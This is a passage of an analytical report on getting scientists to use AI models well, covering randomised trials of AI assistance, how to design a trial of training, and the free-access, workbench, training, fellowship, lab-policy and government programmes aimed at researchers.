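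Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. One of the three researchers, Maxim Massenkoff, works there, and Wilmers took a paid position at the company during the study while on leave from MIT. The recruitment notice named the Gates Foundation and Anthropic as funders, but according to 송's account of the paper, MIT's business school paid for the research and Anthropic contributed only accounts and computing. A Claude model also graded papers that Claude had helped to produce. Any bias toward those papers would have raised the treatment group's scores, which barely changed. The most important results are unflattering to Anthropic, which makes them easier to believe.

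### Programmers and doctors

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel among programmers. It combines three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large American company gave a random selection of their developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by an estimated 26 per cent. The estimate is imprecise despite the large sample, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 per cent.

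Scientists who write code could reasonably expect some of the same gain, and the extra projects in the Claude Code trial seem to be an example. But unlike a programmer, a scientist who has finished the code still has to find out whether the result means anything and write the paper. The assistant was also much simpler than a coding agent, so the 26 per cent figure doesn't show how much agents help now.

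The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the most relevant trial with doctors, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 of them difficult written cases to diagnose. All of them could use their normal digital resources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Experts scored the answers without knowing which doctors had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent.

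The doctors had a model that outperformed them, but having it hardly helped. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they did not test any of these explanations. A short course in prompting might solve the first problem, but it would do little if doctors rejected good advice. Scientists could fail in the same ways, although they can often check the model's answer by running a test, which a doctor reading a written case cannot do. The trial is one of several on GPT-4 and similar models, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence from such trials as limited and mixed.

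### What an adequate trial of training would need

Two of these experiments tested outreach to scientists. One sent a single unrequested email, then tracked revisions for a month and the wording of abstracts for a year. The other, the Claude Code trial, provided two months of free access with tutorials and followed participants by survey for six months. Neither isolates the effect of training. In the Claude Code trial, everyone who received a tutorial also received a subscription. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) describes a smaller trial with the same problem. Its 36 participants came from two American universities. Half got an AI tool for planning statistical tests and brief training in it, and the other half got textbooks, search engines and ordinary software.

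A better trial would randomly assign scientists to receive training, a subscription, both or neither. Researchers could then see whether training or a subscription works on its own, which matters to a university that can afford only one. The trial would also help researchers estimate how much of the gap comes from ignorance.

Getting people to attend training may be the hardest part. *Faculty Experience with Generative AI Integration into the Teaching and Learning Process* (2026) reports that all the university teachers asked knew about the AI training on offer, but none had gone. One felt they knew too little to be ready for it. The training was about AI in teaching, but scientists may well behave the same way.

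Low attendance greatly increases the number of people a trial needs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, use the same kind of calculation to plan a trial with doctoral students and junior female economists. They need 64 people per group to detect an effect of 0.5 and 393 to detect one of 0.2. If only a fifth of the people invited to a course attend, an effect of 0.5 on those who attend becomes 0.1 on the whole group, and the trial needs about 1,570 people per group. Taking the training to scientists, for example by working on their own data in a regular laboratory meeting, would probably be cheaper than recruiting that many.

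Colleagues also teach one another. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft and found that first use spread mainly through social networks. The rollout was not random, but the finding is a good reason to assign whole departments, as the Claude Code team did. If researchers trained half of a department, the other half would learn some of it from their colleagues, and the difference between the two groups would shrink. Assigning departments reduces precision somewhat, because people in a department resemble one another. With m people in each department and a correlation of ρ between them, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large for the same precision. With eight people and a correlation of 0.05, that is 35 per cent more.

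The control group should be free to use whatever AI it likes. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of programmers refused to join a METR trial that required them to do some tasks without AI. These were probably the programmers AI helped most, so METR no longer trusts its estimate of AI's effect. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla avoid this problem by giving their control group a general-purpose AI and promising it the special tool at the end. A trial that trains scientists to use AI could likewise promise the control group the course a year later.

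Besides counting papers and asking people how often they use AI, researchers would need to know which models people use and how much work they delegate, ideally from records that participants agree to share. Experts who don't know who had training should judge the papers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every trial report this kind of blinding. The trial should also test what people can do without AI. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the experiment on programmers mentioned earlier, AI help did not lower understanding among people who used it for explanations instead of delegating the work. A course could teach people to use AI this way, but researchers would need the test to find out whether it had.

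*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* reports a one-day trial at an Indian IT company. Employees were randomly assigned to no AI, a weaker model, or a choice of models that included stronger ones, and their code was graded with hidden tests. A similar trial with scientists would show how much of the benefit depends on the model tier, which a university needs to know before buying several thousand subscriptions.

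Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla have chosen a length of two years, which is long enough for many projects to become papers. But the models will change several times in that period, and a course about one of them would be out of date before the results were in. The trainers would have to keep revising the course, and the researchers would need to publish early results on what people delegate after three months, while scientists can still use the models studied.

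## Programmes of free access, training and outreach

Companies, charities, universities and governments run schemes to get more scientists using AI, or to help them use it better. The largest give away subscriptions. Others build AI models into software for daily research, teach people to use them, put engineers into laboratories or help research groups agree on rules for using them. Only free access has been tested in a randomised trial, the Claude Code trial. Scientists have to apply for most of the schemes, so those who benefit were mostly interested already.

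### Free subscriptions

Cost mainly limits how strong a model scientists can use, and three companies now offer academics their better products free or almost free.

The biggest offer is OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, launched in July 2026. It gives scientists, mathematicians and engineers a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* sets out the terms. The company started with 10,000 researchers and plans to reach 100,000 through 2027. Applicants must work at a degree-granting university with a high level of research activity, and must describe their research and how they plan to use AI. Each can invite four colleagues from the same institution, who count towards the total, so 20,000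 successful applicants could fill all 100,000 places. Participants also get training for their level of experience and help from specialists in fitting the tools into their work.

A year of ChatGPT Pro for 100,000 people is worth $240 million at list price. OpenAI says it has committed more than $250 million to outside research through 2027, a sum that covers these accounts and a $50 million programme for research institutions. Either OpenAI values the accounts below list price or it expects to spend well over $250 million. According to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT to whole universities and gives some researchers credits to call its models from their own programs.

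Anthropic opened 10,000 places on a team plan for scientists some time after June 2026. A standard place is free for a year, and one with five times the usage costs $15 a month. Only the head of a research group at an academic or non-profit institution can apply, and they can then add the rest of the group. This is an odd choice, because professors use coding agents much less than their doctoral students do, and a student whose professor isn't interested can't get a place. Any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits for a single project, though, and Anthropic intends to add more places.

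Biologists and chemists faced another limit besides price. When Anthropic announced the plan, it restricted them to its Opus models because its stronger Fable models refuse professional questions about biology and drug development whose answers could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic was working with the US government on a separate programme to give life scientists its Mythos models, and had just enrolled the first participants.

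Google offers 10,000 scientists free access to the highest usage tier of Antigravity, its platform for AI agents, according to Google's *Gemini for Science*. The three companies' offers total 120,000 places. The world has roughly nine million researchers, so even if each place went to a different researcher, the schemes would reach little more than 1% of them.

In the Claude Code trial, free access led some scientists to use AI more, but having a strong model doesn't by itself get scientists to use it for demanding work. Most messages from academics on OpenAI's free plan are still about reading and writing.

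OpenAI gave a more hopeful comparison when it launched the plan, based on estimates of how long a person would need for each task that researchers gave to ChatGPT or Codex. Among the fifth of researchers who used AI most in their field, nearly 7 per cent of requests were for tasks of four hours or more, compared with 3.5 per cent among the rest. A few long tasks can add up to more work than many short ones. If each long task takes four hours and every other request takes 15 minutes, 100 requests from a heavy user contain 28 hours of long tasks and about 23 hours of everything else. For the other researchers, the figures are 14 and 24 hours. The comparison does not show that more access makes researchers more ambitious, since those with bigger tasks would probably use AI more anyway.

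### What the companies gain

The Claude Code trial shows that free access can work as marketing as well as philanthropy. Six months after the trial began, the share of people paying for Claude Max themselves was 17 percentage points higher in the group given free access than in the control group. In a group of 400, that difference is about 68 subscribers, who would pay $6,800 a month at $100 each. The free access was worth about $80,000 at list price, so Anthropic would earn that back in about a year if all 68 kept paying, though its real costs may differ a lot from the list price.

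The companies gain in other ways too. OpenAI says that participants' feedback will help it improve its models, and its researchers have already used participants' messages in a study. According to Axios, OpenAI urged policymakers in January to pay for AI training and to give more people access to frontier models. Both measures would enlarge its market. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026) calls Claude Science a revenue bet ahead of Anthropic's planned stock-market listing.

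Scientists who accept free access risk becoming dependent on it. A group of five that got used to ChatGPT Pro would need $12,000 a year to keep it after the free year ended. By then the group may also have built its methods around one company's product, and the company can change the price, withdraw the model or block a subject. Scientists can reduce this dependence by having agents write ordinary Python or R scripts, which keep working after a subscription ends. A procedure that sends thousands of documents to a particular model for labelling stops working when the company retires that model, and nobody can rerun it exactly.

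Free subscriptions are also of little use to people who study AI itself. Axios reports that many of them want the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that keeping the weights private helps prevent misuse. Researchers reply that it makes independent evaluation and reproduction harder.

### Software that fits the laboratory

A scientist with a strong model may still spend much of her day copying files between databases, programs and a university computing cluster. Scientific workbenches are meant to take over this work by connecting a model to the tools a laboratory already uses.

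Claude Science is the most fully described of them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), a scientist describes an analysis in ordinary language, and a coordinating agent draws up a plan. The agent has more than 60 ready-made skills and connections in areas such as genomics, protein structure and chemistry, and can start other agents for parts of the job. It asks before using new computing resources, then writes the code and runs it on the scientist's own machine or the laboratory's cluster. A reviewer agent looks for wrong citations, numbers without a source and figures that don't match their code. The program saves each figure with the exact code and software environment, a plain description of how it was made and the whole conversation. Large data sets stay where they are, but the parts needed for each step go to Claude.

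Such a record can make delegation worthwhile even if the model gets no better, because it shortens the checking. Suppose a job takes eight hours by hand and the model gets it right half the time. If describing the job and checking the result takes five hours, delegating takes nine hours on average (5 + 0.5 × 8), an hour more than doing the job by hand. If a clear record cuts the five hours to two, delegating takes six hours and saves two.

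Anthropic presents the product as a response to researchers' distrust of AI. According to *The Claude Science product guide*, 79 per cent of the researchers Anthropic interviewed named trust and reliability as their main barrier to using AI. A record addresses only part of this concern, because it shows what the agent did but leaves the reader to judge whether that was right. Hausfather's impossible 122 per cent came from code that ran as written, and it took a climate scientist to see the mistake. The reviewer in Claude Science is also an AI agent, so it may miss the same errors as the agent whose work it checks.

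Most of the evidence on what workbenches achieve comes from cases that Anthropic and Google chose. Lecoq's team at the Allen Institute used to take up to two years to write a major literature review. He has since built about 20 custom skills in Claude Science. Agents use them to read thousands of papers and store each paper's main claim and key number in a database. One agent then writes each section of the review and another checks its accuracy and citations. He now has about ten reviews, many of them over 100 pages long, though somebody still has to read and check them. Francis's group at the University of California, San Francisco, ran its genetic analyses in about a tenth of the usual time and confirmed the results independently. Lau told Mackenzie that Claude Science seemed to run more of its analysis on the user's own computer than ordinary Claude does, which he liked for privacy even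 though it was slower.

Anthropic also offered credits of up to $30,000 each to as many as 50 projects that would use Claude Science between September and December 2026. Reports from those projects will be useful for learning how groups work with the product, but they can't show how much it helped, because Anthropic picked the projects and set up no comparison group.

Google's equivalent, Science Skills, gives agents access to more than 30 databases and tools in the life sciences. In *Gemini for Science*, the launch post, Kohli and Matias report that a Google team used it to finish in minutes an analysis that normally takes hours, and found possible mechanisms for a rare genetic disease. Google is also gradually opening access to three experimental tools. One has agents propose hypotheses and debate them in a tournament, another writes and scores thousands of versions of a program, and the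 third arranges papers in searchable tables. Google says it is testing its systems with over 100 institutions.

Both companies have built these products mainly for the life sciences, where scientists have used chatbots less than their numbers would suggest. This focus is sensible because biologists' data are scattered over hundreds of databases, but much of biology is bench work, which products of this kind do not speed up. Claude Science also requires a paid or sponsored plan and runs only on macOS and Linux, so scientists whose laboratory computers run Windows cannot use it on them.

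### Teaching scientists to use AI

Most researchers who use AI have taught themselves. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), an American society for policy researchers, surveyed 322 of its members in April and May 2026. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports that 80 per cent had learned by themselves and 43 per cent from colleagues, while only 16 per cent had been trained by their university or employer. In the previous year 84 per cent had used a general-purpose assistant for research or policy analysis, but only 29 per cent had used AI coding tools. One in five felt very confident that they could use AI effectively, and a third were not very confident or not confident at all.

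When asked what would help, 66 per cent of members chose guidelines on good practice, 53 per cent practical workshops on AI coding tools and 40 per cent guidance on data security. More than three times as many members wanted coding workshops as had ever had training from an employer. People who say they want a workshop don't always go to one, just as some university teachers knew about their AI training and skipped it. Members who answer a survey about AI are also likely to care about it more than other members do. But demand this large, in a field full of data analysis, gives professional societies a good reason to try offering workshops.

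Charles Yang of Renaissance Philanthropy, who counted the scientists using Claude Code on GitHub, argues for hackathons. In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* he calls getting scientists to adopt AI coding tools a "national imperative". He says a country's lead in AI for science depends on whether its graduate students use the best coding tools, and that the countries whose students learn first will keep adding to their advantage. He also thinks AI companies have not worked out how to sell to universities, where per-user usage limits and slow institutional contracts get in the way.

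Yang's case for hackathons fits what is known about how people pick up these tools. Engineers at Microsoft mostly started using coding agents because of people they knew, and at a hackathon a beginner can watch a colleague succeed and get help when the installation fails. But his evidence is a count of users, which doesn't show whether people who attended hackathons went on to use agents more than people who didn't. Yang is also an advocate of hackathons, and organised one on environmental permits when he worked at the US Department of Energy, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Charles Yang*.

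Hackathons may also miss the people who most need them. Yang found the lowest use among scientists who had first published three to ten years earlier, but hackathons tend to attract students. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *2025 AI+Science Hackathon Challenges Students to Take On Cutting-Edge Scientific Problems* (2025) reports that all four members of one winning team were doctoral students. Their project used graph neural networks, which learn from data made up of linked points, such as atoms in a molecule. Building specialised models like these is a valuable skill, but it would not teach a student how to delegate an analysis to a frontier model.

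Some researchers teach one another on a smaller scale. Argonne National Laboratory's *Feeling the vibe* describes scientists there trying "vibe coding" in their own research, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting the model write it. Bucknell University's *Workshop* (2026) was advertised as a gentle introduction to agentic AI. University libraries could do more of this, since they already teach people to search the literature, but many are only starting to use AI themselves. In a survey by the information company Clarivate, reported by Research Agenda, 22 per cent of academic librarians said in 2026 that their library was using AI actively or in several areas, up from 7 per cent in 2024.

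Britain has many AI courses, but they are poorly organised. In *Developing AI skills in the UKRI-supported community*, a report for the Innovation and Research Caucus, Stanfield, Nelles and Vorley (2026) used interviews, consultations and workshops to study people supported by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. They concluded that many of these people struggle to find the right training despite heavy national investment in AI education. They also found gaps in basic knowledge of AI, in applying it to particular disciplines and in using it responsibly.

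They recommend that UKRI appoint AI Skills Champions, build training pathways from existing courses, and give stronger guidance on responsible use. These tools spread between colleagues, and a champion whom people already know would make use of that. Someone would also need to revise the pathways as the models change.

### Engineers in the laboratory

Instead of training every scientist, a funder can send AI experts to work with them. Horizon, an American organisation that runs fellowships, has set up an AI for Science Fellowship with Renaissance Philanthropy and two other partners. It will place people who have built AI models in the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories to work with scientists for a year. In Horizon's *The “AI for Science” opportunity*, Yang says the directors of these laboratories told him that a shortage of skilled AI staff with industry experience limited them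 more than computing, data or money.

Yang joined the department in 2023 and heard this while working there, so much of it dates from before coding agents became useful to most scientists. An agent can now do some of what the directors wanted an engineer for. The engineer may still be valuable for knowing what current models can do and spotting jobs that the scientists would not have thought to delegate. That role fits Yang's view that the laboratories lack people who understand the state of the art. He also helps to run the fellowship and was recruiting for it in the interview.

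FutureHouse, a non-profit organisation that builds AI for biology, runs a fellowship that gives early-career researchers large amounts of computing, help from software engineers, and academic advisers. OpenAI's academic plan offers lighter support. Its specialists help participants connect the tools to their research, though each specialist would have to cover a great many of the 100,000 participants.

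Neither fellowship could reach most scientists directly. In a laboratory of 1,000 scientists, one engineer who spent two weeks with each group of ten could help 250 people in a 50-week year. The effect would have to spread from those groups to their neighbours, which is how agents spread at Microsoft, but nobody has measured whether this happens in laboratories. A laboratory could find out fairly easily by drawing lots for which groups get the engineer first.

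### Agreeing on the rules

Some scientists hold back because they don't know what they are allowed to do. Nearly four in ten of the APPAM respondents work at an institution with no formal AI policy, and 91 per cent want clearer standards on disclosing AI use in research. In Oxford University Press's 2026 survey, nearly three quarters of researchers found it unclear how to disclose AI use when submitting to a journal. Forty per cent of those who had recently published an article said the journal had not asked whether they had used AI, and 61 per cent of recent grant applicants said the same of the funder. The publisher has since rewritten its guidelines, and the International Science Council is supporting work on a worldwide reporting standard.

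A research group can settle much of this for itself. In *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026) argue that no single policy suits every group, because groups want different things. The 17 astronomers and other researchers developed the paper from a workshop in Baltimore in March. They describe four exaggerated types of group and what each might allow. The table shows four of the twelve uses they consider.

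| Type of group | What it values most | Writing help | Writing code | Agents working alone | Public cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Leverage | Results from limited resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Craftsmanship | Training scientists | Yes | With limits | Discouraged | With limits |
| Trustworthiness | Reliable, reproducible results | Yes | With limits | With limits | With limits |
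| Data Stewardship | Safe, well-kept data | Yes | With limits | Discouraged | Discouraged |

Writing help is the only one of the twelve uses that all four types of group accept freely. Two of the four discourage autonomous agents, which are the most capable way to use a frontier model, so some of the gap would remain in these groups by choice. A strict Data Stewardship group might also have to turn down a free subscription because it avoids public cloud services. OpenAI's privacy terms for academic users could satisfy some Data Stewardship groups of this kind, but not all.

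To find out which type a group is, Ntampaka and colleagues suggest that each member privately score eleven priorities, such as efficiency, privacy and keeping human expertise, from 1 to 5, and that the group then compare the scores. If a professor gives efficiency a 5 and her students give expertise a 5, they need to talk before anyone writes a rule. The policy can also vary with experience. A Craftsmanship group might keep new students from generating code until they can write it themselves, but let senior members use the same tool heavily.

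One example is the policy that a group of astronomers adopted in early 2025. Members may use AI output only if the tool is secure enough, they would stake their reputation on the output, they know enough to judge it, the work is still properly theirs, and the venue they will submit it to allows this use of AI. They judge security by asking whether they would mind seeing their query on the front page of the New York Times.

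Ntampaka and colleagues also warn groups against policing each other with AI detectors, citing a 2023 test by Liang and others in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of texts by non-native English speakers. Researchers who are not native speakers often gain most from AI's help with language, and they may have little standing to contest an accusation. Ntampaka and colleagues think a group should make it safe to admit using AI, and that whoever uses a tool should check its output rather than leave that to a junior colleague.

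Nobody has tested whether written laboratory policies on AI change what scientists do. Journal policies seem to have had little effect on the amount of AI text in papers, but members of a laboratory see one another every day and would notice if somebody ignored the rules. A written policy could increase AI use among cautious people who were waiting for permission and reduce it among those who had been using AI for everything.

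### Government programmes

Governments spend far more on AI for science than any of these schemes cost, but mostly on data, computing and projects. The largest programme is the Genesis Mission, which the United States launched in November 2025 under the Department of Energy. It connects supercomputers, laboratories, data sets and AI models on one platform and funds research on a list of national challenges. In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Quantum Insider's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reports that the energy department chose 278 projects, which get access to the platform's AI tools, software and computing.

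One of the challenges addresses the limited capacity to run experiments. Four agencies plan to build automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that scientists control from anywhere in the country. If the laboratories work, a biologist at a small university could test hypotheses that she now has no technician to help with. But the government hasn't said how it would allocate time in them, and robots can still do only a narrow range of experiments.

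Training comes later and more slowly. The Department of Energy says the United States must train 100,000 scientists and engineers over the next decade to lead in AI-powered science. In January it asked universities, companies and others how to do this. Its questions covered bachelor's and master's degrees that teach AI alongside a second field, and it published the replies in July in its *Genesis Mission RFI Analysis* (2026). New degrees will not help scientists who already run laboratories, and by the time the first students graduate from them, models will be several generations newer than today's.

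In *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission*, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, invites proposals for fellowships in which companies share the cost and scientists get practical training at federal facilities. Proposals must go through NSF's existing funding calls, and applicants who win funding can also apply for public AI computing.

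In Britain, UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years to 2030 and promises researchers better access to tools, training and infrastructure, according to the government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. UKRI lists up to £250 million for cloud computing for researchers, £36 million to upgrade a supercomputer at Cambridge, and up to £137 million for AI-enabled discovery, starting with new drugs.

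This money mostly helps scientists who build or train their own models, and they do need computing on that scale. A sociologist who wants to use a frontier model to clean her data needs a subscription and someone to show her how to use it. At list price, a year of ChatGPT Pro for 100,000 scientists would cost less than a twentieth of the $5 billion that the American agencies have committed. Governments may be wise not to buy these subscriptions, given the risk of dependence and how fast the products change, but they have left access and training for scientists like her almost entirely to the companies that sell the models.

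### The schemes compared

| Obstacle | Schemes | Reach | Who pays | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free plans from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Up to 100,000 places, 10,000 and 10,000 | The companies | Randomised trial of free Claude Code found more regular use but no clear rise in papers |
| Poor fit with daily work | Claude Science, Google's Science Skills | Mainly life scientists | The companies, and users through subscriptions | Cases chosen by the companies, interviews with three early users |
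| Lack of skill | Hackathons, workshops, champions proposed for the UK | One campus or laboratory at a time | Universities and charities | No comparison with people who did not attend |
| Lack of AI specialists | Horizon and FutureHouse fellowships | US national laboratories, early-career biologists | Charities and non-profit bodies | Yang's account of what laboratory directors told him |
| Unclear rules | Group policies, publishers' guidelines | Any group that writes a policy | The groups and publishers | No tests of group policies |
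| Lack of computing, data and equipment | Genesis Mission, UKRI programmes | 278 energy department projects so far in the US | Taxpayers | Too early to tell |

The rows overlap, and a scheme that removes one obstacle can still fail because of another. This may be why more than half of the people in the Claude Code trial did not become regular users, despite free access and tutorials.

### Obstacles without a scheme

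No scheme is aimed at scientists who tried a weak or old model, gave up and never went back. They are unlikely to apply for a free subscription to something they think doesn't work. The experiment in which thousands of authors were emailed AI-written criticism reached people who had not asked for help. A funder could adapt the idea at little cost by asking grant holders for an analysis they had already finished, running a current model on it and sending back the result. People who know the right answer could judge the model in an hour, as Raju did with his unpublished physics problem.

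Researchers also lack time to learn. By SciNet's estimate, they have under 15 hours a week for research, so spending 40 hours learning to use an agent well would take up nearly three weeks of research time. Hackathon participants have to find this time themselves, and companies offer training without releasing anyone from teaching or administration. A department could free up time by cancelling a few committee meetings, which would cost it less than the subscriptions.

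These programmes still serve researchers with confidential data badly. None of the three free plans lets a group run a frontier model on its own machines, because the companies don't share the weights. Public computing facilities could run models with downloadable weights, but neither the American nor the British programme promises ordinary research groups a ready-made service for this.

The offers may also widen the differences between institutions. Researchers at leading universities already use coding agents more than others do. OpenAI's plan is open only to universities with high research activity, and it started with places such as the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Lecturers at teaching colleges have less money and fewer expert colleagues, so they might gain more from free access, but they can't apply. The plan covers the sciences, mathematics and engineering, while the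 arts and humanities, where use is lowest, have no comparable offer.

Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, argue that social and institutional factors hold back AI's benefits to science more often than technical ones do. They work for Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available models. The obstacles they name include badly aligned incentives, gaps between experts in a field and experts in machine learning, and too little recognition for people who prepare data and maintain shared tools. The fellowships address the gap between the two kinds of expert, but no scheme described here changes how universities reward data preparation and tool maintenance. A postdoc who spends a month building a reliable pipeline for her department has less time to write papers, and her next employer will probably judge her by how many she has published.

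Subscriptions and courses can't resolve the objections some scientists have to how companies obtained their training data or to the energy the industry uses, and it isn't clear that anyone should try to change these scientists' minds. A Craftsmanship policy can at least help scientists who worry about their skills, by letting them use AI as a tutor while they keep writing their own code.
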